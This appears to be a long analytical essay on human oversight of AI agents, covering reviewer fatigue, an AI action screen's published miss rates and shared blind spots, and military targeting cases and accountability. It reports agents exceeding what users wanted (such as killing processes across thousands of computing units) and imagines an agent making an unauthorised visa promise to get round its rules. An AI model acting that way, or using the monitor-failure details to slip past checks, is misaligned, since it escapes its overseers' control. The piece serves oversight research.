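The number of failures can also grow even when their share of the work does not. In the researchers' estimates, the average developer's total pull requests rose by 80% and reverts rose by 40%, so the share reverted fell by about a fifth. A software company may gladly accept more failures in exchange for that much more output, but an agency whose failures expose people would care more about the number of failures.

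Public code projects show a similar decline in review, though part of it reflects who uses the agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes, and the rate for AI-made changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after adjustment for each contributor's output. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI-made changes could be detected. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source changes made by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

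### Whether overseeing AI wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so the supervisor gets worse at the job as well as busier. This can happen quickly through approval fatigue, or slowly through the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired developer approves a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the company trains its next model on such approvals, that model will produce more summaries of the same kind, and the next developer will find it even easier to approve them without thinking.

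The evidence for these effects varies. The case of Anthropic's testers is consistent with the account of fatigue. For lasting damage to people's skills, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own reports and on studies of other tasks, including one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays with AI. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk rather than an observed effect. Experienced users of Claude Code still interrupt it, so they haven't stopped paying attention entirely.

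Mitchell and colleagues propose about twenty remedies and recommend combining several of them:

- The supervisor records their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- The agent completes a whole unit of work, which the supervisor reviews together instead of step by step.
- The organisation plants known errors and watches for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same.
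- Supervisors take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- The person who approves the work is not someone who benefits from its approval.

They admit that measuring supervisors this way is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. The last remedy would have been awkward for the company that He and colleagues studied, because its target rewarded developers for getting more changes merged.

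These remedies also reduce how many agents one person can supervise. Suppose an officer works without AI one day a week and takes a ten-minute break every hour on the other four. That leaves two-thirds of the original supervising time, so an officer who could cover 30 conversations can now cover 20. If an agency adopts the remedies but keeps the same number of agents per officer, officers won't have enough time to follow them.

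Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that explanations can mislead people and that no interface prevents fatigue over a long shift. The third is that well-aligned AI won't need human oversight. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training AI on the approvals of exhausted people could make matters worse.

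The first and third replies are persuasive for now. The second is right that tools aren't enough, but it may understate how much they help. In Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers, a tool caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the people did.

### Screening actions with a second AI

That tool is an AI system that reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer. Anthropic calls the arrangement auto mode, and in August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans for individuals and teams. It works in four steps:

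1. Routine actions, such as reading a file or editing code inside the project, go ahead without a check.
2. A fast filter looks at every other action and answers yes or no, leaning towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model considers the action again at greater length and makes the final decision.
4. The agent receives a blocked action back with a reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to go to a person.

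In one case inside Anthropic, the screen stopped an agent from killing processes on roughly two thousand computing units and shutting down training jobs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature that hands the approval to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

Anthropic has published error rates for an early version. On 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, the fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the fast filter missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full process's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

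To see what these rates mean for a supervisor, suppose a developer's ten agents take 1,000 actions a day that would otherwise need approval, and five of those actions are dangerous. Suppose also that the developer reviews every action the screen flags, spends a minute on each, and judges them all correctly.

| | Requests for the developer | Time needed | Dangerous actions the screen misses |
|---|---|---|---|
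| No screen | 1,000 | 16.7 hours | – |
| Fast filter only | 89 | 1.5 hours | 0.3 |
| Both stages | 8 | 8 minutes | **0.9** |

Using both stages of the screen raises the share of dangerous requests among those that reach the developer from one in 200 to about one in two. The developer therefore has much more reason to read each one, and the problem of rare targets seen in the laboratory experiments mostly disappears. However, the screen lets through 0.9 dangerous actions a day that nobody reviews. The fast filter alone would miss fewer, but it would send the developer about eleven times as many requests.

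Without the screen, a developer who clicked through all 1,000 requests as Anthropic's testers did would let through 4.3 of the five dangerous actions, so the screen is a large improvement for ten agents. But it also frees most of the developer's day, and an employer may want to fill that time with more agents. At about 50 agents, the screen misses as many dangerous actions as the developer without it did with ten, and at 100 it misses twice as many.

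Later results come from stronger versions of the screen. The screen blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it on synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People choose which mode to use, and may choose differently for risky work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

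Screening actions doesn't reduce the work of reviewing finished code, and may add to it. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, each of which someone should review. Reviewers have begun to use AI to decide what to read. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of the developers surveyed used AI to choose which parts of a change to focus on, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests.

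### Shared blind spots

A screen is most useful when it catches what the agent missed, which is less likely if the two are similar. The early version of Anthropic's screen ran on one of the company's Claude models, as the agent does. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) warn in *The CASE Framework* that agents built on the same model may fail together, and recommend different models for critical work. If two independent screens each miss 17% of dangerous actions, only about 3% get past both, but if both screens miss the same actions, 17% still get through.

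Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the screen had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. If the user's instruction was vague, both the agent and the screen may have interpreted it too broadly.

The experiment with the testers suggests that people add little as a backup to the screen. According to Anthropic, the screen blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people blocked only six of the 116 it missed. That is about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the screen blocked. Some commands apparently look harmless to both people and software. Six is too few to give a precise rate, but adding these testers to the screen would have raised the total caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

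A screen's error rate also applies only to the agents it covers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own AI disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. An intelligence agency should therefore ask what share of its agents' activity the screen checks, as well as how often the screen is right.

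### Whether human oversight must fail

Telukunta and colleagues make a more sweeping claim, that unaided human oversight of AI agents "fails mathematically, not managerially". They base this on the Law of Requisite Variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Variety means the number of different things a system can do. According to the law, a controller can hold a system steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances. They argue that because the number of things agents can do grows very quickly as they gain tools and work together, while a person's capacity stays about the same, the person must eventually fall behind.

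Their first formula doesn't establish this:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

Here H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the variety of the overseer's responses, and H(A | O) is how uncertain the agents' behaviour remains once the overseer's response is known. The right-hand side is the amount that the response reveals about the behaviour. This can never exceed the variety of the responses, so the inequality holds for every possible overseer. It holds even for one who is asleep, because a response that never varies reveals nothing and both sides are zero.

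Their second formula can fail:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G stands for the help a person gets from tools such as summaries, automatic sorting and AI assistants. Without help, G is one, and the person's variety has to match the agents' directly. Whether a person can do this depends on what counts as variety.

Suppose agents can take 1,000 kinds of action and an overseer has ten possible responses. Ashby's reasoning assumes that, under any one response, different actions lead to different outcomes. The overseer can then reduce the possible outcomes to 100 at best, so they can't guarantee the one they want. If every action needs its own response, Telukunta and colleagues are right.

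Permissions can reduce the number of actions a developer has to respond to without reducing the number an agent can take. If an agent can write only to a copy of the code and has no password for the live system, then 990 of its 1,000 possible actions might have the same outcome, a copy that the developer can delete. The developer then needs only ten responses, one for each remaining action.

Telukunta and colleagues include restricted access in their list of controls and describe it as a way to reduce variety. They could fairly reply that an overseer who has such restrictions isn't unaided. But then their claim is only that people need some help, which may be as simple as withholding a password. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) design a system around this idea. A "behavioral envelope" defines what the agents may do, software outside the agents enforces it, and work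 pauses at certain points until a person gives permission. Their prototype of selected parts shows that such limits are feasible, but not how well they would work in a large organisation.

Permissions work well for code because the type of action often shows how dangerous it is. Deleting a live database is risky whatever the reason, and running a test on a copy rarely is. An AI agent that approaches potential assets needs permission to send messages, and the danger is mostly in the content of those messages. An agency could still limit whom the agent writes to and how often, and block attachments and payments. Within those limits, the agent could write a kind message or one that terrifies the reader. The agency could allow only messages that an officer had written in advance, but it would then lose most of the flexible conversation it wanted an AI agent for.

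## Military target approval at machine speed

Military officers also approve what software proposes, sometimes within seconds, but they cannot reverse a missile strike the way a developer can usually restore code after approving a bad command. American air defence crews in Iraq in 2003, Israeli intelligence officers during the Gaza war and American forces in Iran in 2026 all had the formal power to refuse a target but still approved wrong ones. Lack of time explains only some of those mistakes.

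### Patriot crews in Iraq

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at hostile ones. In semi-automatic mode it waits for an operator to authorise each shot, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

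Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor.

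The battery's crew also had very little to check the classification against. The Tornado's encrypted identification signal had probably failed without the aircrew knowing. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted signal, but the battery didn't have the codes for it. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The software's criteria were also very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the battery's crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

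After this, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they put the launchers on standby, but they left the system in automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Radio interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired at the false target as soon as a launcher was ready, and the missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

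The commanders had added a human checkpoint, but the officer in charge of it opened it without realising. A case officer could easily make the same mistake with AI agents. For example, the officer might pause forty agents, then restart them to read their drafts, without realising that this makes the software send every queued message.

### Training and trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. But it also found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries faced nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

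A very accurate system can still produce untrustworthy alarms when real threats are rare. The two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, an error rate of about 0.005%. But there were so few real missiles that two of the 11 American engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. An operator who correctly believed that Patriot almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile could therefore still be wrong to trust its missile alarms.

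Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but neither the software updates nor the training dealt with the problem properly. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. Their training was largely what the Army's own inquiry called "rote drills", which taught them to carry out a procedure quickly but not to doubt what the screen showed. Hawley had warned of these dangers in a 1992 paper. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks further back, to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. This fits the Tornado case, in which engineers had set the broad classification criteria long before the crew saw the radar symbol.

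American policy required "positive human control" over such weapons. According to Hawley, nobody clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

The two proposed remedies differ somewhat. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agreed but, for much the same reasons as Bainbridge, doubted that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system. He also accepted that a large missile attack could overwhelm any crew that tried to approve each shot.

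After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that authorisation, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to launch nothing more that Patriot needed to stop.

The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications and added oversight to the chain of command. But in tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when events did not go as expected.

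### Lavender and the 20-second review

Some Israeli officers reportedly spent less time approving each air strike on a person's home than a Patriot crew spends deciding whether to fire at an incoming missile, although the officers had no such deadline. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published that April by +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an AI system that helped choose the people to target. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war.

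Before the war, they said, the army would mark only senior militants to be bombed in their homes. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each person, find the address and work out when the person was there. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended these home bombings to every member of Hamas's military wing. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely their data resembled those of known militants. At its peak it marked 37,000 people.

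About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the militant groups had no women in their military wings. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the check took only a few seconds.

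At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, a hundred people would need about 46 days. An army could do that much work, or approve fewer strikes while it did. Another officer told Abraham that checking was worth the time only for senior commanders, and that the army accepted the risk of error for junior militants. This puts the effort in the wrong place if the aim is to protect civilians. Killing a junior militant has less military value, but mistaking a civilian for a militant of any rank kills an innocent person.

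The check for sex would have caught few of the errors that Abraham's sources described. They said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who used a militant's old phone. Suppose ten of every hundred people marked are not militants, and two of those ten are women. Removing the women raises accuracy from 90% to about 92%.

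The 90% figure is also only an average. A random sample of several hundred can measure it to within a few percentage points, but doesn't show which people were listed wrongly. The figure applies only to the threshold that the staff tested. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers under pressure from superiors attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold added more police officers and civil defence workers to the list, so its accuracy probably fell. The figure also excludes errors in the next step, in which other software tracked each person to a house, possibly through a phone that somebody else now carried.

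The army denied much of this in a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. This doesn't directly contradict the officers' accounts of how they reviewed targets in practice, because the army was describing its rules.

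The army's claim that it uses no AI to identify militants is harder to accept. According to Abraham, the head of an Israeli military data science centre described in a 2023 lecture a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The speaker said the army had used it in 2021, but stressed that people made the final decisions.

Outsiders have established fairly little since then. The Guardian's report, published at the same time, drew on the same six officers, as The Washington Times (2024) noted, so it is not independent confirmation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a larger scale. The New York Times reported in December 2024, in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers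 risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. That supports Abraham's claim that the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, but it doesn't confirm how long officers spent on each name. The British defence think tank RUSI concludes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully check the reports unless the army opens its systems.

Even if every detail is right, people made the most important choices. They decided to bomb homes, and they chose how many civilian deaths to accept, where to set the threshold and how little checking to require. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* makes this general point. The officers who approved individual names had much less influence on the results than the people who wrote the procedure.

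### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps staff select targets. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026).

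That is one target every 86 seconds. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 10,000 minutes, which would keep seven people busy for 24 hours without a break.

| Review time per target | Reviewers working non-stop for 24 hours | People on eight-hour shifts, busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 1 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | **7** | **30** |
| 1 hour | 42 | 179 |

These figures leave out the proposals that reviewers reject. If reviewers reject one in three, they have to examine 1,500 proposals to approve 1,000, and the staff must grow by half.

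Still, the United States military could surely find 45 reviewers, or even 270, for the opening of a war. Planners can also review buildings and bases weeks before striking them. The speed of the strikes therefore doesn't prove that anyone rushed the approvals. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets or how long the reviews took.

An earlier claim about Maven suggests that the number may have been small. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that with Maven, about 20 people in the targeting cell of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the efficiency of the cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had some 2,000. The study compared how much targeting work each cell could do, using a series of exercises for the first and a real war for the second. It doesn't show that the 20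 would have caught as many wrong targets.

If 20 people each work an eight-hour shift and do nothing else, they have a combined 9.6 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while 2,000 people have 16 hours. Much of that time probably went on work that software does better, such as moving data from one system to another. But a team of 2,000 gives more people a chance to see a target file and remember something about the place.

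### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the dead were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026).

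Press reports attribute the strike on an Iranian school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The most detailed investigation, by Bloomberg, cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation and also mentions old satellite images and staff cuts. Its headline overstates the role of AI, which the article presents as only one of several contributing causes.

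"Ignored warnings" is also a slightly misleading description of what Bloomberg's sources said, because commanders apparently never saw the warning. According to *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026), a Russian state media report on Bloomberg's findings, an analyst studying possible targets noticed several years before the war that the site had changed, and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official database from which the military chose its targets, so the information didn't reach commanders.

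These explanations mostly fit together. An old record would explain why the school was on the list, and the unconnected tool would explain why nobody corrected the record. Staff cuts and too much faith in the software could explain why nobody rechecked the target before the strike. But the causes call for different remedies, and officials may prefer to blame a database or a program rather than a decision by their superiors. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, outsiders can't tell how much each cause mattered.

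Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India (2026) reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Both could be true, because if the official database listed the school as a naval base, software that recommended striking it would have worked as its makers intended. Palantir's reply doesn't settle whether they should have made the software check the age of the record.

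Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). In October, the retired general David Petraeus also said he believed a human had made the final decision. They are probably right, but a human's approval is weak evidence that the decision was good. A person could have carefully reviewed a file for ten minutes and still approved the strike because the file listed the school as a military building.

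The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon hadn't released its findings.

### The case for targeting software

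The real alternative to these systems is a tired officer with several databases and a telephone, not the ideal human reviewer that critics sometimes compare them with. Software can check every target on a list against the newest satellite image every night. It could also have searched the analysts' notes along with the official database, and might have found the warning about Minab. The US military seems to accept this argument. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

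Software doesn't get tired or angry. B., the senior Israeli officer, trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is a serious point, because people in B.'s unit had lost friends and relatives on 7 October. However, B. also described superiors shouting for more targets and officers responding by lowering the threshold. Angry or frightened people could therefore still decide how high a score justified killing someone.

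Better records may be the most underrated benefit. A targeting system can log which images a reviewer opened, how old each one was and how long the reviewer looked at it. The Defense Science Board often lacked the data to determine what had gone wrong in the Patriot incidents. With a good log, investigators could quickly find out whether the people who approved the Minab strike had rushed, and whether a recent image was available to them.

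As with coding agents, much depends on whether commanders use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. In RUSI's view, the Israeli army used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

### Too little time or too little information

Review can fail because reviewers have too little time to find an error that the available evidence would reveal, or because all their evidence comes from the same source as the error. Adding reviewers or reducing the number of targets helps only with the first problem.

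| Decision | Time for review | Evidence that could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute, or under ten seconds | Identification codes and a wider air picture, which the crew lacked |
| Lavender, by the officers' account | About 20 seconds | Raw intelligence, which officers did not have to examine |
| Minab, by Bloomberg's account | Unknown | An analyst's note in an unconnected tool, and recent images |

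The Tornado crew lacked both time and information. More time would have given them more information, because the aircraft would have turned and the radar would have supplied new evidence. Extra time improves a target file only if someone updates it. The site in Minab had been a potential target for years before the war, so the military had plenty of time to discover the school, and one analyst did.

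Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. In five cases, something in the file reveals the mistake, such as two addresses that don't match. In the other five, the file is consistent but out of date. Seven people reviewing around the clock, at ten minutes per file, might catch the first five. Fourteen people with twenty minutes per file would still miss the other five. If the team of seven instead added two minutes per file to check a recent image from outside the file, it would need about one and a half more people and might catch several of the remaining errors. An image wouldn't settle every case, because a school can look much like a barracks from above. But a wall that had stood between the school and the base for about ten years would at least have given a reviewer reason to question the target.

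The outside evidence has to be independent. Three databases that copied the same old entry will match, and a reviewer who consults all three will feel more confident for no good reason. A second AI system that checks the first one's work from the same file creates the same false confidence.

This failure also differs from automation bias. Skitka's students had the correct readings on the same screen as the bad advice. If Bloomberg's account is right, a reviewer of the Minab file could have looked at everything in it and still approved the strike.

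A case officer who approves AI-run approaches could face both problems. An officer supervising three hundred conversations has too little time to check them. Even with only three, the officer sees a profile the software compiled, messages it wrote or received, and the reasons it gave for its choices. If the software has mistaken a junior clerk for a senior official, or a hostile service is writing the replies, spending more time on the transcript may not reveal it. A report from another asset or a call to a colleague who has met the person might.

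Before hiring more officers, an agency could test whether its current ones lack time or independent information. It could plant errors in a set of test cases, then give some officers twice the usual time and others the usual time plus one independent source. If the officers with more time catch more errors, the agency needs more staff or fewer conversations. If only those with the extra source do better, it should spend the money on better access to outside information.

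## Who is accountable when one person signs for many systems

Suppose an officer supervises 50 AI agents, and each has eight exchanges a day with a potential asset. The officer properly reads 40 of the 400 exchanges. In one of the other 360, an AI agent keeps a hesitant official talking by making an unauthorised promise of visas for the official's family. The official copies a document in return, and the police find the copy. Under SCSP's plan, a named Responsible Officer would answer for this, although nobody at the agency had read the promise.

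Naming an accountable person is still useful because investigators know whom to question, and that person has a reason to object to a bad plan before it starts. Being named may also make the person more careful, though in experiments accountability worked better with students than with airline pilots. Whether naming someone is fair, or prevents the next failure, depends on what that person could have known and changed.

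### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. But a learning machine changes its behaviour as it runs, so at some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it. Matthias concluded that it would then be unfair to blame either of them, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

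The visa promise was a foreseeable kind of error, although it looks like such a gap because neither the officer nor the developer wrote it or could have predicted that particular promise. Anyone who sets 50 persuasive programs to work on strangers should expect some of them to promise too much. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that in negligence law, too, harm can be foreseeable even if the exact way it happens is not. On that view, an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the risk its deployer takes on. Here the deployer was the agency, and the officer may only have inherited the risk.

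In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control. The title compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's cases include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

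One way to tell fair blame from scapegoating is to imagine an equally good officer with the same workload. If officers can read only a tenth of the exchanges, chosen at random, nine in ten replacements would also have missed the promise. Dismissing this officer would do almost nothing to prevent a similar failure. Blame would be fairer if the officer had ignored an alert, or had time to read 40 exchanges and read only five.

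An agency can punish the officer for a system's failure while holding no one accountable for setting the caseload. The officer then serves as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, and there is a responsibility gap because no one answers for the caseload.

### Tracking and tracing

SCSP's principle of meaningful human control rests on two conditions, tracking and tracing, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI agents. A system tracks a person's reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Tracing requires at least one person who understands the system and can answer for it.

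An officer can test tracking by telling all 50 AI agents that protecting the other person now matters more than getting a reply, then checking whether their messages change. It also matters which reasons the agents track. Baum and colleagues distinguish reasons close to a single action from the plans and values behind it. A self-driving car may brake and give way correctly and still ignore its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an AI agent could obey a rule against offering money but offer visas instead.

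Fifty copies of a well-designed AI agent could all track the officer's reasons, even if the officer has little evidence that they do. Tracing is harder at that scale, because the officer has to understand what all 50 can do in 50 different situations. That knowledge may also be split between a developer who knows the model and a case officer who knows the target, and a chief of station doesn't gain what they know by signing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a similar "many hands problem" in European AI law.

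### Commanders who answer for what they did not see

An experienced officer might reply that commanders have always answered for more than they see. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an example from Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, Ramos's snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts seemed to confirm it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

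The reply has some merit, because if people were accountable only for what they saw, generals and hospital directors would be accountable for little. But Ramos decided to fire, using reports from people whose judgement Ramos knew, while the officer in the visa case made no decision about visas.

Command responsibility, the legal doctrine for commanders whose forces commit crimes, is a closer comparison. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, military commanders are guilty if they had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine wouldn't apply directly to the visa promise, because it covers war crimes and other grave offences, the United States hasn't joined the court, and software can't commit a crime. But lawyers developed these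 tests for people who answer for acts they didn't commit, as the officer does.

A complete log makes the knowledge test risky for the officer. Every exchange is on file, so an investigator could say the officer should have known about the promise. But reviewing the day's 400 exchanges at five minutes each would take the officer more than 33 hours.

Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish. The officer can switch off any of the AI agents, but preventing the promise might have required a smaller caseload or a different model, and other people may make those decisions. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what a commander in another country could do. By similar reasoning,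 the person to hold responsible for the visa promise is whoever knew the workload and could have reduced it. This is a better reason to name a chief of station than the hope that the chief will read the conversations.

Human subordinates are also responsible for their own actions. Each of a commander's 50 soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, report it, or stand trial for obeying it, and none of this is true of 50 AI agents. Baum and colleagues add that a manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters?" and learn something from the answer. An AI agent hasn't absorbed a service's values over years of working there, and a good answer from it doesn't guarantee good behaviour later.

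Baum and colleagues therefore want the person in charge to write down the rules, the values and when the system should stop to ask, then inspect the results and revise them. That person owes an explanation when something goes wrong, even without being at fault, because they had a chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. In the visa case, the officer would have to explain the instructions and the choice of which 40 exchanges to read, but any punishment would depend on fault. The distinction is sound, but it may make little practical difference to an officer whose career suffers after every explanation.

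### Courts and human review in name only

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based *solely* on automated processing. A company can try to avoid the rule by adding a human reviewer, so courts have had to decide how much the reviewer must contribute.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had blocked drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and said that a risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software raised an alert. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver and based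 its final decision on the conversation. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, notes that the lower court had accepted the human review.

*Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, concludes that human intervention can't be symbolic and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber lost on this point because it had no evidence of such intervention. A list of staff on duty wouldn't have helped, but records of decisions that reviewers had changed would have been much better evidence. An intelligence agency could keep the same records for its officers.

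The drivers won information about the decisions, but not their jobs back. In Ola's case, the information they wanted included a "fraud probability score" and how the company allocated journeys. Eurofound, an EU agency, records that the court rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold relevant explanations, and that Uber was back in court over the matter that October.

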